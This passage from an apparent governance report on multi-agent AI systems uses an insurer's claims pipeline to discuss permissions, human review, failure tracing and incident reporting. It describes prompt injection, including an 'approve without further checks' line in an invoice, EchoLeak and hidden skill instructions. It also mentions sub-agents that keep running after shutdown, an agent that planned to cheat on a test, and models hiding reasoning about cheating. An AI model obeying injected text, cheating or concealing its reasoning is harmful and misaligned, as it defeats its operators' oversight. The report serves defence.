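A list of links also helps staff follow untrusted data through the system, which IMDA calls taint tracing. An invoice, for example, is untrusted because anyone can write anything on it. The intake agent may copy part of the invoice's text into the description of the loss, which the assessment agent then reads. An instruction hidden in the invoice, such as "approve without further checks", could therefore reach the assessment agent even though that agent never saw the invoice.

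One named person should answer for the system as a whole. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person to answer for each agent, but some failures have no single faulty agent. Suppose the intake agent leaves out a date it can't read, as instructed. The assessment agent fills the gap with the current policy year, also as instructed, and the payment agent pays a claim the policy didn't cover. If each agent had a different owner, all three owners could show that their agent had followed its instructions.

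The two frameworks differ on who may fill this role. IMDA allows an organisation to tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, while Reid and colleagues ask for a named owner. A named owner is better, because a supervising agent can't be held to account and naming a department doesn't tell staff whom to call to stop a payment run at night. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, divides the work on a three-agent report-drafting system among a risk team, the developers and the people who check the drafts, but one use-case owner remains accountable for the system's responsible use.

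### What each agent may do

When an organisation divides work among several agents, it can give each of them fewer permissions. IMDA considers this an advantage of multi-agent systems and advises against creating a single all-powerful agent. At the insurer, the intake agent reads documents from strangers but can't make payments, and the payment agent never reads those documents. But each division adds a handoff where information can get lost.

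This separation achieves nothing if the intake agent can get a payment made just by asking. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program that has permission to do something does it at the request of one that doesn't. According to Reid and colleagues, agents are particularly prone to it because developers generally don't train language models to question the authority behind an instruction.

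To prevent this, an agent that delegates a task should pass on only the authority that the task requires, and never more than it has itself. If the assessment agent starts a sub-agent to look up the weather on the day of a loss, the sub-agent needs to read one weather database and nothing else. The software should check authority again immediately before any consequential action, especially after a handoff or a delay. In the procurement example, a second check would have found the $10,000 limit.

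The framework has to define "consequential". IMDA suggests asking for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. For the insurer, that could mean any refusal, any payment above $1,000 and any change to a customer's bank details.

A limit on single actions doesn't stop an agent from repeating a small mistake. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, authorises its payroll agent for one monthly run at a time, with a ceiling on the total, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those bounds. The insurer could similarly cap its total daily payments. On a normal day it might pay 200 claims for spoiled food, averaging $300, or $60,000. A fault that doubled every payment would push few of them above $1,000. With a ceiling of $75,000 a day, payments would stop after about 125 claims, and the insurer would have overpaid $37,500. Without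 a ceiling, the same fault would cost $300,000 if nobody noticed it for five days.

IMDA generally prefers limits enforced by software over instructions in a prompt. An agent may lose track of an instruction during a long task, or a claimant may talk it into an exception, but a payment system that enforces the limit would still reject the transaction.

### Stopping, reversing and retesting

Reviewers need the power to pause the agents, withdraw their access to tools, cancel pending actions and return the work to people. The framework should also cover what happens when the person in charge doesn't answer. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if no human supervisor is available. That works well for payments but badly for a flood victim waiting for an emergency advance, so the insurer would need a second person on call for such cases.

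Switching off an agent can leave its sub-agents running, invisible and ungoverned, as Reid and colleagues describe. They recommend a stop signal that reaches every sub-agent, with time limits and a cap on the number of agents in case the signal fails. If a sub-agent normally finishes in two minutes, the insurer could end it automatically after ten. The insurer should also rehearse a shutdown by stopping the intake agent during a test and counting what is still running.

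A change to one agent can cause a failure in another, so IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which changes trigger a review. Suppose a developer tells the intake agent to write the day before the month, while the assessment agent still expects the month first. The assessment agent would read a loss on 3 April as a loss on 4 March, perhaps before the policy began. The intake agent would still pass every test of its own work. The insurer should therefore test the whole chain again, in stages, whenever it changes a model, prompt, tool, permission or link.

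### When human review becomes a formality

Human review achieves little if reviewers don't have time to check the claims properly. The insurer handles about 476 claims per working day. If each check takes five minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, one reviewer can check 72 claims a day, so the insurer needs seven reviewers to check them all. Two reviewers would have only about 90 seconds for each claim.

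Reid and colleagues describe how review deteriorates under such conditions. Reviewers start to trust the agents too much, repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skill to do the work themselves. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

One recommendation is to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. Software can handle low-risk, reversible actions without human approval. For example, an insurer might send only refusals, large payments and unusual cases to people. If these make up 30% of claims, two reviewers can just manage the 143 cases a day. After a storm that triples the number of claims, there would be 429 cases a day, and the agents would have to wait.

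IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agents are doing well. If the intake agent misreads one invoice in 500, a flawless reviewer with 72 claims a day would find a misread invoice about once every seven working days, so their override rate would be almost the same as that of a reviewer who never looked.

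The insurer can tell the two apart by planting errors. Two a day would give it 42 tests of each reviewer every month. A reviewer who found 38 of them would be doing the job, while one who found 20 would be missing about half. If reviewers still miss that many when they have enough time, the insurer shouldn't treat the review as a control and should cut back what the agents may do. The insurer also has to remove every planted error before payment.

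The objection that human review becomes a formality therefore holds for organisations that ask people to approve everything, but it is much weaker when people do only a few reviews and someone measures the results. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that reviewers keep the skills they need to judge the agents.

### What to add because data is scarce

When failure records are scarce, many of a framework's limits rest on guesses instead of known failure rates, and people tend to forget that a number was a guess once it has become a rule. The insurer should write down each assumption, the evidence for it and what would lead the insurer to reconsider it.

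| Assumption | Evidence so far | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent misreads no more than one invoice in 500 | 10,000 simulated claims | Five misread invoices in 1,000 fully checked claims |
| The agents affect one another only through the two handoffs | The design diagram | A file or service that two agents have both written to |
| The supplier announces every change of model | The contract | A clear change in the results of 200 test claims that the insurer reruns every week |
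| Customers file their claims in person | None | A claim that an agent appears to have filed |
| Customers complain when the insurer wrongly refuses a claim | None | A wrong refusal in a random sample, with no complaint from the customer |

A trigger must not go off so often that staff learn to ignore it. At a true rate of one in 500, the insurer would expect two misread invoices in 1,000 claims. If errors are independent, about 86% of such batches would contain at least one, so a single misread invoice would make a poor trigger. A trigger set at five would go off in only about 5% of batches at that rate, but in about 97% if the true rate were one in 100.

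Limits should tighten as soon as a trigger goes off and loosen only when there is evidence to support it. A quarter without reported failures counts as evidence only if somebody was looking for failures. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's framework, doesn't let its own IT agent make security changes or deploy to production. It will consider letting the agent do some of this work once it has seen the safeguards succeed in real environments.

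It also helps to give every relaxed limit an expiry date. If permission to pay up to $2,000 ends after six months or when the model changes, somebody has to justify it again with recent evidence. Otherwise, the higher limit would stay in place until somebody found a reason to object.

### What the published frameworks add

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework, which IMDA published on 20 May 2026 and updated on 5 June, has a section on multi-agent risks. It covers agents that misunderstand one another, agents with conflicting goals (such as one that grants refunds and another that blocks them), and pricing agents that settle on high prices without being told to collude. IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, and that organisations limit the memory agents share. Reid and colleagues list the framework among guidance on single agents, but they refer to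 the January 2026 version.

IMDA cites Gradient Institute's 2025 report in its discussion of these risks, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. IMDA also notes that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk. Its framework covers who does what inside a company better, and its case studies show how firms have divided the work. Reid and colleagues explain in more detail how failures arise between agents and who can act once other organisations are involved. They leave out failures of single agents and say little about how agents interact with people, so an organisation can't rely on their framework alone.

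Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026), the American agency, announced on 1 May. It covers risks from an agent's own behaviour and from its components, integrations and downstream use (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*). Reid and colleagues class it as guidance on single agents, but some of it should carry over to multi-agent systems, because a link to another agent is also an integration. The agencies recommend building in security controls from the outset and deploying agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*).

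OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a 2026 edition of its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Reid and colleagues class this as single-agent guidance too, but they cite its advice to check authority again at every privileged action, including after a handoff. A security list is most useful for anticipating attacks. The insurer's most common failures, such as an agent misreading an invoice, involve no attacker, so the insurer shouldn't expect such a list to cover them.

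Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, offers a simpler way to decide how closely to monitor an agent, based on the stakes, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and the agent's affordances, meaning what it can do. The insurer has to apply these factors to the chain as well as to each agent. The amount the intake agent enters on its form determines what the payment agent sends. The insurer should therefore rate the intake agent by what the other agents will do with its output, even though it looks harmless on its own because anyone can correct the form.

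The insurer's first framework could take its division of responsibilities from IMDA, its controls on links from Reid and colleagues, and its list of attacks from the security guidance.

### Evidence that the controls work

The clearest evidence is that telling an agent what not to do often fails. Reid and colleagues cite experiments by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries for several people, despite explicit instructions to protect it. The Mireshghallah paper dates from 2023 and 2024, so its rate may not apply to current models. However, Yang and colleagues reported in April 2026 that models get substantially worse at withholding information as a conversation goes on. Both results support the advice to give an agent only the data it may pass on.

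Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most effective ways to stop errors from spreading. They cite Barrak's study of agents working in a chain, and engineers at GitHub who blamed failures between agents on "missing structure, not model capability". They give no figure for how many failures structured handoffs prevent. A handoff form with a required field for the amount will catch a missing value but not a wrong one, such as $10,500 instead of $1,050.

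Like clearer roles in ChatDev, other controls have helped in experiments but have not solved the problem. Zhu and colleagues tested prompts that reduce conformity, including by adding an agent that argues against the majority. In open environments, Qu and colleagues found in 2026 that instructions hidden in the documentation of agents' add-on skills regularly got past the defences of four major agent frameworks.

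Companies report more about savings than about safety. Dayos told IMDA that it had replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year, but the case study doesn't include an error rate. Cyber Sierra, which uses agents to answer compliance questionnaires, reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes, but doesn't say how many answers were wrong.

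Most of this evidence covers one control at a time. It can justify particular choices, such as enforcing permissions in software, but it doesn't show how far a complete framework would reduce the insurer's failures. The insurer will have to measure that itself, and planting errors is the easiest way to begin.

### What a small organisation can leave out

A framework is proportionally more expensive for small organisations because some of its costs are fixed. If a central identity system costs $3,000 a month to run, it adds 30 cents to the cost of each claim at an insurer with 10,000 claims a month, but $15 at one with 200. Checking a claim by hand costs the same at both insurers.

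A small organisation can avoid much of this work by giving its agents less to do. For example, a broker with eight employees might use one agent to sort emails into folders and draft replies that an employee reads and sends. The inventory fits on a page, and the manager is the owner. The agent delegates nothing, so there are no permissions to narrow and no sub-agents to shut down. The broker still needs to keep a short list of assumptions, regularly check a sample of sorted emails and test the agent whenever the supplier changes the model. It may not need an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider first whether a fixed sequence of steps that uses a language model would be enough.

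Larger companies already adjust governance to the risk. At Dayos, the agent handles about 60% of IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the repair, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. The drug company MSD has a lightweight approval route for agents with little autonomy. These cases show that low-risk agents don't need the full process, but MSD has 75,000 employees, so its experience is weak evidence about what a small firm can manage.

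Suppliers are a harder problem because a small buyer has little power to demand logs or advance notice of a new model. When a supplier's product lacks such features, IMDA suggests looking for an alternative or narrowing the use, for example by withholding sensitive data from the agent. The broker can let such an agent sort emails but shouldn't let it send money. The broker should count the controls that a payment agent requires as part of the agent's cost, and go without the agent if it can't afford them.

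## How can a failure be traced when several agents took part?

To trace a failure through several agents, an investigator has to find out what each agent received and produced, then rerun the system with the suspected cause removed. Software can suggest where to look, but it is often wrong. In tests published in October 2026, the best models found the decisive step in about half of the short logs and 39% of the longer ones.

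### One wrong payment, three agents

Suppose the insurer now gives its assessment agent both the original invoice and the intake agent's record to compare. A customer claims $1,050 for a broken fence and sends a faint scan of the invoice. The intake agent records $10,500. The assessment agent looks up fence prices on a builder's website, writes that the amount is plausible and approves the claim. The payment agent sends $10,500, and an auditor notices the mistake five weeks later.

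Two weeks before the claim, a software update stopped attaching invoices to the assessment agent's input. The agent should have compared two figures, but without the invoice it had only one, and it approved the claim instead of asking for the invoice. The insurer has a complete log of everything the three agents wrote, but the log contains no sign of the update because the assessment agent never mentioned that the invoice was missing. Anyone who reads the log will probably blame the intake agent, because the wrong figure first appears in its output.

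In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that a log of outputs shows the order of events but not the information each agent had when it acted. They reviewed 184 failures from an earlier collection and concluded that in at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from outputs alone.

Some evidence also disappears over time. The builder may have changed its prices since the claim, so the auditor can't check whether $10,500 looked plausible on the day, and the supplier may have replaced the model.

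Even with all the evidence, the auditor won't be able to trace the failure to just one step. The insurer would have paid the right amount if the intake agent had read the scan correctly. It probably also would have if the update had left the invoice attached, or if the assessment agent had asked for it.

### System, context and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They adapted the idea from fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake.

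| Type of cause | What it covers | In the fence claim | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | The update that stopped attaching invoices | Change logs, system documentation, logs of the surrounding software |
| Contextual factor | The task, the tools and the available information | The faint scan, the builder's price page | The customer's documents, copies of web pages, tool versions and error messages |
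| Cognitive error | A failure to observe, understand, decide or act properly | The misread amount, the approval without an invoice | Reasoning text, outputs and actions |

A cognitive error here is a visible flaw in an agent's behaviour. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but system and contextual factors cause them. If the auditor stopped at "the intake agent misread the invoice", the insurer might reword that agent's instructions and leave the update in place.

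Outsiders often can't trace a failure very far. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions and that an attacker could place them in an inbox Copilot had access to. They couldn't establish whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. An investigator would need the logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defences to determine which happened.

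The boundaries between the categories aren't sharp, and Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category suggests a useful repair. They work through only one case, EchoLeak. Nobody seems to have tested whether two investigators applying the framework to the same incident would reach the same conclusion.

### How often software finds the decisive step

Tracing a failure by reading logs by hand is slow, so *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could do it. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling them, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. For each failure, the model had to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, which the paper defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned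 the failure into a success.

Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the log of a failed multi-agent run and asked which agent and which step caused the failure. GPT-4o read the log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly narrowing it to one half. It named the right agent most often when it had the whole log (53.5% of cases). It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but only in 14.2% of cases. On logs of more than 90 steps, it almost never found it.

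Two later studies each changed one thing. Chen and colleagues used better records, collecting 220 failures from three agent systems and keeping each agent's inputs, instructions and tool results. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used better models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on logs from Who&When.

| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
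|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 failures, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues | The same failures, full records | 66% | 30% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short logs (9 steps on average) | 67% | 52% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long logs (29 steps on average) | 82% | 39% |

The figures for Zhang and colleagues and for Zheng and colleagues are the best results from any method or model, so the two figures in the same row may come from different methods or models.

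Full records raised Chen and colleagues' step accuracy by about three quarters. An organisation can therefore make its failures easier to trace by keeping full records, without waiting for better models. Newer models also seem to help, but the evidence is limited. Judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. Their 39% on the long logs would then be 11 correct answers out of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 58%.

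Early mistakes are the hardest to find. In one of Chen and colleagues' systems, the software found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the log but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until much later, and errors cascade through a chain of agents in the same way.

In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the wrong result. Their software maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where one corrected it. They report beating the previous best step accuracy on Who&When by 3.45 points on long logs and 4.40 on short ones. *DCFA* (2026) also maps the links between steps, because methods that rely on a model's own reasoning tend to give shallow answers and do worse on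 long logs.

### When experts disagree about the cause

The right answer depends partly on the rule used to assign blame. In the fence claim, the intake agent would be at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule because it made the earliest mistake. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the assessment agent would be at fault, because when a later agent has the job of catching an error, they count its failure to do so as the decisive step. The software update can't be the answer under either rule, because the answer has to be a step in the log.

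Experts disagree about which steps are faulty even without competing rules. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another accepts starting with code.

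In and colleagues conclude that models appear bad at tracing failures only because earlier benchmarks accept a single answer. They asked models to rank the faulty steps and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched experts' votes. On runs of about 33 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Combining it with two OpenAI models raised the score to 0.50.

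Ambiguity explains some of the low scores but not all of them, because a better model can score much higher even when the test accepts only one answer. On the long logs of Who&When, GPT-4o found at most about 12% of the decisive steps, even when Zhang and colleagues combined two of their methods. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% in Zheng and colleagues' sample of those logs.

The insurer can use such software to decide which part of a log to read first, but shouldn't discipline a developer or blame a supplier based on its output. The results may be more useful when combined across many failures. On the long logs, all of Zhang and colleagues' methods attributed the most failures to the same agent as the experts did. If the software attributed 35 of 50 wrong payments to the insurer's intake agent, the insurer would have good reason to examine that agent first. It should still check a few cases by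 hand, since software that tends to attribute failures to the earliest mistake would produce the same count.

### What the insurer should record

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent's record with the execution trace that programmers use to find a bug. Such a record has to include whatever could have influenced the agent. At a minimum, the insurer should keep these items for every claim:

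| Item | What it could settle in the fence claim |
|---|---|
| Model and software versions | Whether the agents handled the claim before or after the update |
| Instructions | Whether the assessment agent had orders to compare the two figures |
| Messages, as each agent received them | Whether the invoice reached the assessment agent |
| Copies of retrieved documents | What the builder's price page contained on that day |
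| Tool calls and their results | Whether the agent tried to open the invoice and got an error |
| Permissions | Whether the agent could have fetched the invoice itself |
| Approvals | Whether an employee or only another agent authorised the payment |
| Times | Which events came first |

Each entry also needs the claim number, or nobody can match the intake agent's record with the payment it led to. Ezell and colleagues add the model's settings, such as its temperature (which controls how much its output varies), so that the run can be replayed.

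All this can be recorded without replacing the agents. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and their models to copy every request and reply, without changing the agents' code. The insurer could do the same, but would have to collect permissions and employees' approvals from other systems.

### Testing a cause by replay

An investigator who suspects a cause from the log can test it by restoring the system to the moment before the suspected step, changing one thing and letting the agents continue. *DoVer* (2025) describes software that automates this by turning a suspected cause into a specific edit, replaying the run from that step and comparing the outcome with the original.

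For the fence claim, the insurer could restart at the handoff to the assessment agent with the invoice reattached, using a dummy payment system so that the customer isn't paid twice. If the assessment agent now rejects the $10,500, that one rejection proves little, because the agent can act differently on two identical runs and might have rejected the claim without the invoice too.

The insurer therefore has to repeat the replay, both with the change and without it. These results are invented:

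| What the insurer changes | Replays in which the agent approves $10,500 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 of 20 |
| Attaches the invoice again | 2 of 20 |
| Removes the price page | 13 of 20 |

If the invoice made no difference, a gap as wide as 14 against 2 would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments. With only three replays of each kind, the agent might approve twice without the invoice and never with it. But if two of six replays end in approval, chance alone would put both in the group without the invoice one time in five.

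The missing invoice was therefore one cause of the overpayment. Replacing $10,500 with the correct amount in the intake agent's record would also have prevented it. The insurer should repair the software and ask customers for clearer scans. The two approvals with the invoice attached also show that the assessment agent sometimes misses a mismatch it can see.

The edit must not reveal the answer. If the investigator told the assessment agent that the invoice was really for $1,050, the agent would probably reject the claim whatever had caused the original mistake. The method in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) guards against this by keeping the scoring results and the judging model's explanation out of the edit.

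Replay has helped automated tools only a little so far. When Chen and colleagues let their software rerun the system to check its diagnoses, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. They mostly replayed single steps and expect larger gains from wider experiments. Liao and colleagues ask a language model whether a repair would have worked, without replaying anything. The experts who labelled the Who&When benchmark also relied on judgement, so its reference answers are partly untested.

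A replay also needs the original conditions. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the insurer can only test how a different one behaves.

### What an agent's reasoning text can prove

An investigator will naturally look for an explanation in the agents' reasoning text, which can reveal a lot. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote out a plan to cheat on a test before carrying it out, and the outside investigators of the July 2026 attack relied on such text to work out what the agents were trying to achieve.

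However, what an agent writes doesn't always reflect what caused its action. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not match the basis of their answers, and evidence that models penalised for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide it. In the fence claim, the assessment agent wrote that the price page made $10,500 plausible, but it approved the claim almost as often when the insurer removed the page. The page therefore probably had little influence, although 20 replays could miss a modest effect.

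Zheng and colleagues found another gap between what a model writes and the information inside it. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the internal activity of small models processing failed runs. On the short logs, the classifier found the decisive step 48% of the time using Qwen 7B's internal activity, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because only the classifier had learned from labelled failures. The insurer couldn't use this method on a rented commercial model, because it has no access to the model's internals.

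The insurer should treat reasoning text like a witness statement and test it by replay when the case matters.

### How long to keep the record

A full record makes failures easier to trace, but it also gathers sensitive data in one place. A claim file may contain bank details, a home address and medical documents, and an attacker who reached the log would get them all. Ezell and colleagues report that many developers and deployers delete logs quickly because of privacy policies or storage costs. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies.

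If the insurer followed the 30-day rule, it would have deleted the record of the fence claim five days before the auditor looked for it. One of the failures in Wu's personal assistant went unnoticed for 60 days. Some suppliers also agree to store no data for approved customers, which protects privacy but leaves the customer's own log as the only one.

Storage would cost the insurer little. If each claim took 20 megabytes, a year of claims would take 2.4 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard disk. Protecting the data and controlling who can read it would cost more.

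Fear of litigation also gives organisations a reason to keep fewer records, because legal privilege is unlikely to protect those they make routinely. According to Ezell and colleagues, the law on AI incident data is unclear enough to discourage organisations from documenting incidents fully. But without the log, the insurer couldn't show that an employee had checked a payment or that a customer had sent a false invoice.

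They recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, extending it when an incident needs investigation, and suggest longer periods for riskier uses, such as financial decisions. The insurer could keep full records for six months and preserve the whole file as soon as a customer complains or an auditor finds an error. After six months, it could delete the customer's documents but keep the versions, permissions, approvals and times, which contain little personal data. It should keep full records of refused claims for longer, because a customer may take many months to learn that a refusal was wrong.

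## How could organisations share failures they will not publish?

An organisation can report a failure in confidence to a body that removes the organisation's name, compares the report with others and passes on the lessons. Aviation and banking have had such schemes for decades. There seems to be none for businesses that use AI agents, and most laws on AI incidents cover only severe harms or the developers of the largest models. None of the AI laws described below would require the insurer to report a misread invoice that it caught before payment.

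*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body, while information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that they can learn from one another. The insurer's contained failures fall mainly under information sharing.

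### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each reporting system by seven choices. The table applies these to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and to ORX, an association through which banks pool data on their losses.

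| Choice | ASRS | ORX |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning, and estimating future losses |
| Who reports to whom | Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics report to NASA | Banks report to an association they own |
| Type of event | Safety problems | Financial losses from errors, fraud and failed systems |
| How far the event has gone | Hazards and near misses | Losses of at least €20,000 |
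| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, but members must then report |
| Anonymity | NASA removes the reporter's identity | Members can't see which bank had a loss |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts, a monthly bulletin and a public database | Members receive the pooled data |

A reporting system's goal limits its other design choices. The system can aim to help people learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible for them, but Wei and Heim found that few systems do both. People will stop sending voluntary reports to a body that can also fine them. Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for the two goals.

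Collecting reports from more kinds of people usually gives a fuller picture. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of employees, according to Wei and Heim. Those who report pesticide incidents include farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because each sees a different part of the harm. Different parties also know different parts of an agent failure. The insurer knows that it paid $10,500, the customer knows that the invoice was for $1,050, and the supplier knows whether it changed the model that week.

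### How pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA soon handed the programme to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines.

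A pilot who makes a mistake fills in a form describing what happened, with their name and contact details on a separate strip. A NASA analyst reads the account and may phone the pilot for missing details. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and removes other identifying details before adding the account to the database. If the hazard is urgent, such as a misleading runway sign, NASA alerts the people who can fix it.

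The pilot gets some legal protection in return. The FAA can't use the report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the mistake wasn't deliberate and the pilot has no recent violations.

ASRS has received more than two million reports. Wei and Heim attribute its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. They also report that ASRS has revealed hazards that no other source had captured. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the reports, since the share of mistakes that pilots report is unknown.

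Copying the design doesn't guarantee that a new system will work. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### How banks pool their losses

A group of large banks founded ORX in 2002. Members record each operational loss above a set threshold in a common format, with the dates, amount, part of the business and type of event. They send the records to ORX, which checks them, hides the source and returns the combined data. A bank that has never had a large payment error can therefore see what such errors have cost others.

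Regulation gave banks a strong reason to join the pool. Under the international capital rules agreed in 2004, a bank that wanted to use its own model to calculate capital for operational risk had to include data on losses at other institutions. Regulators have since dropped those models, but the pool was well established by then.

ORX comes much closer to a true count than ASRS because its members commit to reporting all their losses above the threshold. A loss also leaves a trace in the bank's accounts, so a member that left one out would risk discovery. A near miss leaves no such trace because no money moves, as when the insurer's payment limit blocks the $10,500.

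The €20,000 threshold can also hide agent failures that repeat. One misread invoice costs the insurer $9,450, well below the threshold, but at the higher of its two error rates the insurer makes 20 such overpayments a month and loses $189,000. Banking rules generally require banks to group losses that share a cause. Under such rules, the insurer would have to report the 20 overpayments as one event, but only if its staff noticed the shared cause.

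A pool that shares its data only with contributors also gives firms a reason to report failures. In the earlier example of 101 firms, publishing a failure cost a firm $180,000 on balance, and each report saved every other firm $10,000. Suppose a confidential report costs only $5,000 to prepare. A firm that contributes one receives reports worth $1 million from the other 100 firms, while a firm that refuses receives nothing. However, a firm could still submit one trivial failure and keep the serious ones to itself.

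### What agents lack

Several of the conditions that helped pilots and banks are missing for organisations that use agents.

A regulator can waive its own penalties but can't stop customers from suing. Pilots mainly feared the FAA, so the FAA could remove much of the risk of reporting. The insurer mainly fears lawsuits from customers, and only a legislature or a court can protect a report from being used as evidence. Such protection would probably matter a great deal, since 72% of doctors in a survey of healthcare providers cited by Wei and Heim said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports had this protection.

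A pilot can describe a mistake from memory, but a clerk at the insurer who wants to report a misread invoice would need the claim file and the agents' logs, which belong to the employer. The insurer would have to approve the report, so its management and lawyers would also need to see a benefit. Some of ASRS's sister programmes are partnerships with labour unions, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

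Anonymity is harder in a small group. Removing a bank's name from the report of an ordinary loss hides its identity well when more than a hundred firms belong to the pool. But if an Australian insurer reported a failure among seven agents that handle claims for spoiled food, competitors would think of Allianz. The pool would have to describe the system more vaguely, or wait until it could combine several similar reports.

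Banks also started with shared categories for losses, while AI has no agreed definition of an incident. Wei and Heim add that competition makes AI developers reluctant to share technical details and that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. The insurer's reports should therefore leave out prices and premiums.

A scheme is still possible, and METR has already persuaded companies to share two agent incidents anonymously. In a commentary for SC Media, the founders of AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, propose that deployers pool agent failures, anonymously where necessary. They name as models ASRS and CyberAcuView, through which insurers share data on cyber losses. They have a commercial interest in such data, but they are right that companies running similar models would benefit from one another's findings. Insurers might not need a new body, since they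 have pooled operational losses through their own consortium, ORIC, and could add a category for agents.

### What the law requires

The main laws on AI incidents set these duties:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The national market surveillance authority | Nothing automatically |
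| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, involving one of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | A frontier model causes death or injury through loss of control, a catastrophic risk materialises, stolen or altered model weights lead to death or injury, or a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
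| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident at a large frontier developer | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |

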